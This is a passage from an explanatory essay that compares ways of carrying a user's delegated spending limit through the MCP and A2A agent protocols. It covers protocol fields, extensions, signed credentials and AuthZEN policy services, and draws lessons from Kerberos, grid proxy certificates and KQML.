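| Part of the 500 euros remains | The share that belongs to this agent alone | A record of what the agent has reserved and spent |
| Nobody has made this payment already | An identifier that stays the same on every attempt | The payment service's own records |

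The pointers need as much protection as the limits. If the address for checking a grant's status is in an unsigned field, an attacker can replace it with the address of a server that reports every grant as valid. The issuer should therefore put the address in the signed part of the token, or the payment company should use one it already knows.

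## Which layer should carry the metadata?

Ana's 500-euro limit can reach the payment tool inside the message or in a credential sent with it. It can also stay with a service that the payment company checks when the call arrives. The choice determines who has to agree beforehand and what happens to the money when one company doesn't support the chosen method.

### Four designs for one payment

**Required fields in the core protocol.** MCP and A2A could require every request to state who ordered the work and within what limits. Ana's assistant would write `max_eur: 500` into its A2A message, the finance agent would copy it into the MCP call, and the payment tool would reject a call without it. The protocols would also have to define a signature, since the finance agent could otherwise write any number. Both groups of maintainers would have to accept the change. In MCP, an interest group on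 authorization can comment on a proposal, but only the maintainers can accept one (Model Context Protocol). Coordination may have become easier in September 2026, when Google moved A2A into the foundation that already hosted MCP (Trent, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, 2026).

The metadata could go in an **optional standard extension**. MCP already has extensions for authorization, including one for corporate environments. They are off by default, and the client has to support them explicitly. An extension for spending limits would need support at every hop of Ana's payment, and an A2A agent that doesn't recognise it may ignore it.

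Ana's limit could travel in a credential beside the message, such as a Biscuit or an OAuth token, typically in a web header. If the payment company issued the token, it also defined `payee` and `amount_eur`, so only the assistant, which writes the limits, has to learn those definitions. The finance agent can pass on a Biscuit without understanding the limits in it.

**A policy service consulted at each call.** The payment company's enforcement point could describe the call to a separate service, which answers yes or no. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN standard, final since January 2026, defines this exchange. As Olivier explains in *MCP authorization standards* (2026), the question has four parts: a subject, an action, a resource and a context. For Ana's payment it might look like this (the properties are invented):

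```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "ana",
                "properties": { "agent": "finance-agent.example" } },
  "action":   { "name": "make_payment" },
  "resource": { "type": "account", "id": "ana-current",
                "properties": { "payee": "Harbour Print",
                                "amount_eur": 480 } },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-12-11T15:00:00+01:00" }
}
```

A draft profile adapts AuthZEN to MCP. Each tool's input description specifies how to turn a call into an authorization request, using the call's arguments and the fields of the caller's token. If the request is refused, the client gets a protocol error and the tool doesn't run, so the client can't ignore the refusal. Olivier's company, Cerbos, sells a service that decides these requests, but AuthZEN lets a company buy the enforcement point and the decision service from different vendors.

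The policy service still has to get the 500-euro limit from somewhere. Ana could have left a standing instruction with the payment company, or a token could carry the limit. Without either, the service can apply only the company's general rules, which may allow 5,000 euros.

| Design | Who must agree | If the finance agent lacks support | If the payment tool lacks support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | The maintainers of both protocols, their developers, and the companies on what each limit means | The tool refuses the call | It pays without checking the limit |
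| Optional extension | The companies at each end of every hop | The limit gets lost at the finance agent | It pays without checking the limit |
| Credential beside the message | The issuer, whoever writes the limits, and the payment company | The tool refuses the call, if it requires the credential | It pays on the finance agent's own token |
| Policy service | The payment company and its service, plus whoever supplies Ana's limit | No effect, if Ana left her limit with the payment company | It applies its usual checks |

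The last column is nearly the same for all four designs. If the payment company accepts the finance agent's ordinary token for any payment, none of them can enforce Ana's limit. The company has to refuse payments from her account that arrive without a limit it can check. A protocol's specification can include that rule, but only the company can apply it.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind make the most detailed case for richer protocols. They argue that handing over a task means handing over authority and responsibility too, and that safety has to be built into the protocols if millions of agents are to hire each other.

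Tomašev and colleagues find gaps in both MCP and A2A. They say MCP gives a caller either full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to limit the caller to reading, for example. This overstates the problem in the current version, in which a server can require a different scope for each call, but MCP still has no common way to write such a restriction. A2A has no standard place for a chain of signatures and no structured way for two agents to agree on scope, cost and liability before work begins. Agents have to negotiate these terms in ordinary language, which Tomašev and colleagues consider brittle.

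They sketch several additions. An A2A task could include a `verification_policy` listing the evidence the client will accept as proof of completion. For Ana's invoice, that might be a receipt signed by the payment company, and a finance agent that couldn't supply one would have to decline the job at the start. Agents could also answer a request for quotes with signed bids that include a price, a duration and a forfeitable deposit. MCP could gain a monitoring stream with four levels of detail, from a sign that the agent is still running to its full internal state.

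For permissions, they propose a Delegation Capability Token, which wraps a resource's credentials in the restrictions of a macaroon or Biscuit. In their example, the token lets a sub-agent read one project folder on Google Drive and nothing else. They add that someone should also manage the access permissions directly. This is a sensible precaution, because a sub-agent with another route to the drive could bypass the token.

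So even this proposal puts the permission in a credential. Its message fields mostly cover what two agents have to negotiate, such as evidence, price and progress. Tomašev and colleagues describe the additions as illustrative rather than definitive.

Tomašev and colleagues also want verification to be mandatory for some classes of task, including financial transactions, because in a competitive market an agent that skips expensive safety checks can charge less and finish sooner. An optional extension would face the same pressure, since a finance agent that ignores limits never has to turn down a job. But a dishonest agent can fill in a required field and still ignore it, so the check has to be compulsory for whoever moves the money. The same paper proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a full record of authority for every weather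 lookup.

### Why MCP and A2A stop where they do

The Model Context Protocol documentation says that the core framework handles the common case, in which a user interactively lets a client access a server on their behalf. Extensions cover situations that don't fit, such as background services with no user present to approve access, and companies whose central login system sets the policy.

A2A's maintainers deliberately left identity out of the message. According to A2A guidance from 2025, message payloads contain no user or client identity, and the parties establish it in the web layer instead. The A2A Protocol specification's guiding principles include reusing well-understood standards and following established enterprise practice. A post on DEV Community summarizes the approach as treating agents like ordinary enterprise applications. Authorization remains specific to each implementation,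 and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that this is because it depends on information only the server has. Another of the specification's principles is that agents can work together without revealing their plans or tools, and a record naming every agent that helped would fit poorly with that principle.

These are good reasons not to invent a new login system, but they are weaker for Ana's payment, because an ordinary enterprise application seldom acts for someone two companies away, and there is little established practice to follow. According to a draft hosted by the IETF (2026), agent protocols lack a consistent basis for accountable delegation between organisations, so developers build each connection separately, with uneven security. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) cites an open request on MCP's issue tracker for explicit support for exchanging tokens on a user's behalf.

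MCP's maintainers made agent identity one of five top priorities in their roadmap of 22 August 2026, according to *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026). They mention agents that act for absent users or pass narrower permissions to sub-agents, and they want MCP to build on existing standards. This points more towards sending credentials alongside the message than towards adding new fields to it.

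### Would a standard field have a standard meaning?

Supporters of protocol fields argue that without them, two organisations with no prior dealings share no definition of a limit. Zhu and Cai (2026) review the research in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* and conclude that MCP and A2A make agents interoperable but do not make delegation trustworthy.

Opponents answer that organisations don't agree on what authorization is. *MCP authorization is a non starter for enterprise*, from a company that sells networking software, objects to MCP's consent page because an employer's policy, not the employee, grants access to the employer's systems. Systems also handle delegation differently. A Biscuit treats it as narrowing a permission, whereas Hardt's person server makes a new decision at each hop. A required `delegated_by` field would name Ana in one system and a company's policy in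 another, and it might have no value for a background job.

The supporters can fall back on a smaller demand. The protocol could define only a container for typed limits and let banks, hospitals or whoever needs the types define them. It would also require a receiver to refuse any request containing a limit it can't interpret. An extension can't impose this requirement, because an agent that doesn't support the extension won't follow its rules. This seems to be the best argument for changing the core, and it requires no agreement about euros or payees. However, more requests would fail, at least until the common types were widely supported.

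### Limits and arguments that come later

Olivier objects to OAuth scopes mainly because the authorization server fixes them before the agent makes its call. Calling the same `get_record` tool may be harmless for one record and cause a data breach for another, and a scope can't distinguish between the two calls.

That holds for a scope such as `payments:write`, but not for every token. A macaroon can carry a caveat such as `amount_eur <= 500`, which the payment tool's code tests once it knows the amount. But a token can't contain a condition that nobody had thought of when it was issued. If the payment company later learned that forgers were using a certain bank, its policy service could still stop Ana's payment.

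The policy service depends on tokens in turn, because it needs them to identify the user the agent is serving. According to Olivier, no widely adopted field reliably carries that information across every hop. Olivier also reports George Fletcher's view that companies can handle delegation between them with contracts and added transparency, while consumer cases like Ana's are still unresolved. Combining a token that names Ana and her limits with a policy service that reads it does more than using either alone, but the payment company still has to decide whose tokens to trust.

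### Leaks and lost headers

Software logs message bodies, saves them as conversation history and feeds them to language models, so a credential in the body can end up in all three places. Ordinary software outside the model normally handles web headers. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* goes further and recommends keeping the keys that prove possession of a token outside the agent, in a more predictable component that uses them on the agent's behalf.

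This objection is strong for bearer tokens, which anyone who steals the message can use, but weak for a limit such as "at most 500 euros", which gives a thief no authority. The limit could go in the message body while the token stayed in the header, if a signature tied the two together.

A header belongs to a single web request. If the finance agent takes Ana's job on Monday and resumes it on Thursday, Monday's header is gone unless the operator saved it, but the message is still part of the task. Long tasks are therefore some reason to use protocol fields, or at least a standard way of attaching a credential to a task. Headers are also unavailable to an MCP server that runs locally over STDIO.

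### Fixing a standard later

Opponents also warn against fixing fields too early. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes how a mature standard changes. OAuth is nearly two decades old, and she thinks any change to it deserves particular attention because so much software depends on it. In September 2026, its working group held a series of meetings on whether old assumptions still hold for agents, including one on how a program should prove that it holds the key to its token.

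MCP has changed much faster. Its early authorization rules made each MCP server act as its own authorization server, and a later revision separated the two again. AI Engineer (2025) describes this as MCP losing and then recovering OAuth's third software role. The list of accepted MCP proposals includes one that removes the protocol's dependence on sessions and another that deprecates three features, including Roots. Clients used Roots to tell a server which folders to work in. It was the closest thing to a scope limit in MCP's core messages, but it was advisory, so a badly written server could work outside those folders.

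Designers can evidently fix mistakes in a young protocol, which weakens the case for waiting. But removing a security field is riskier than removing a convenience field. An old client may keep sending a limit that new servers no longer read, and its user would have no sign that the limit had stopped working.

### Which proposals compete?

Much of the argument over layers treats the proposals as rivals. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, a comparison from December, starts instead from the functions that an authorization system for agents has to provide. Four of them bear on Ana's payment:

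| Function | Flanagan's question, in short | Proposals that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and mission | What is the agent trying to do, for whom, within what limits? | Hardt's AAuth, capability tokens, structured permissions |
| Identity and authentication | Which software, operator or principal is involved? | AIMS, signed agent cards, Hardt's AAuth |
| Context and evidence | What information supports the decision, and how reliable is it? | Provenance labels, actor chains |
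| Policy and supervision | Who decides whether to allow the action? | AuthZEN, Hardt's AAuth, the authorization server in a token exchange |

The functions are Flanagan's, and the last column is based on what the proposals do. Most proposals cover one row and need something else for the others, but they can be combined. For example, AIMS, now a document of an IETF working group on workload identity, can establish that the finance agent is calling. A capability token can supply Ana's limit, and an AuthZEN service can use both to decide whether to allow the call.

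Hardt's protocol competes more directly because it covers three rows. Hardt argues that OAuth relies on developers registering their software with known services in advance, while agents discover services as they go. Kasselman and colleagues apply existing standards instead. The other proposal called AAuth, by Rosenberg and White, extends OAuth. According to the slides in IETF's *AI Authorization (AAuth)*, a long-running agent would choose a scope from a plain-language description and ask a person to approve it. The payment company could support both AAuth proposals, but it would be paying for two ways to get the same consent from Ana. Hardt's protocol could also be used with AuthZEN, since a person server could send its queries to an AuthZEN service. Hardt's draft has also become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which publishes AuthZEN.

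### What happened to earlier systems

**Grid computing.** A scientist who sends a job to a distant computing centre may need it to fetch data in her name after she has logged off. RFC 3820, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004), standardized a way to do this. She signs a short-lived certificate for the job, and the job can sign another for a helper. The certificate is a credential separate from the message. It can limit how many more times her authority is passed on and include a policy in any language the two sides choose. Software that doesn't recognise the part containing these fields must reject the certificate.

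The standard defines only two simple policies, one that passes on all of the user's rights and one that passes on none. Passing on only some rights requires a policy language that both ends understand. Tuecke and colleagues also considered recording who had delegated to whom, but left it out because they couldn't agree on what the record should contain. Research grids, including the one that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, adopted the certificates. In 2019 the collider's grid published a profile for OAuth-style tokens to replace them.

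**Kerberos**, a login system from the 1980s that Microsoft later built into Windows, lets a user's computer pass on tickets so that a service can act for her. The current standard, *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005), gives each ticket a field for authorization data. A server that finds an unfamiliar entry there must refuse the ticket, unless the issuer marked the entry as safe to ignore. A2A has no such rule for callers' limits.

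Microsoft used the field mainly for its own data about a user's groups. It later added a list of the services a delegated request has passed through, which it describes as useful for auditing. A Windows administrator limits delegation by recording centrally which other services a given service may contact on its users' behalf. Kerberos became very widespread, but mostly inside organisations, where one administrator can set the rules for both ends.

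**Agent languages.** Researchers designed KQML in the early 1990s so that programs could exchange questions and facts. FIPA, a standards body, finalised a similar language in 2002. Messages in both languages could name an ontology, a shared vocabulary for their contents. Supporters of protocol fields want roughly the same thing for limits. Neither core message format had a field for authority. *Secret Agents* (Thirunavukkarasu, Finin and Mayfield, 1995) proposed adding authentication and encryption to KQML, and FIPA wrote a security specification in 1998 but left it out of its final standards. Neither language came into wide commercial use.

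The two widely adopted systems both put delegated authority in credentials and rejected restrictions they didn't recognize. Neither produced a common vocabulary for detailed limits, and the record of earlier parties was either missing or meant for auditors. Experience with the ontology field suggests that providing a place to name a vocabulary isn't enough to get companies to share one.

Where the metadata was placed may have had little to do with any of these outcomes, though. Kerberos spread with Windows, and KQML and FIPA might have failed even with excellent security fields, because few companies then had agents that needed to talk to each other. Grid users also belonged to research projects that had vetted their members and agreed on whose certificates to accept. Ana's assistant and the finance agent may have no such agreement, since the assistant may have found the agent only a minute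 before sending it her invoice.
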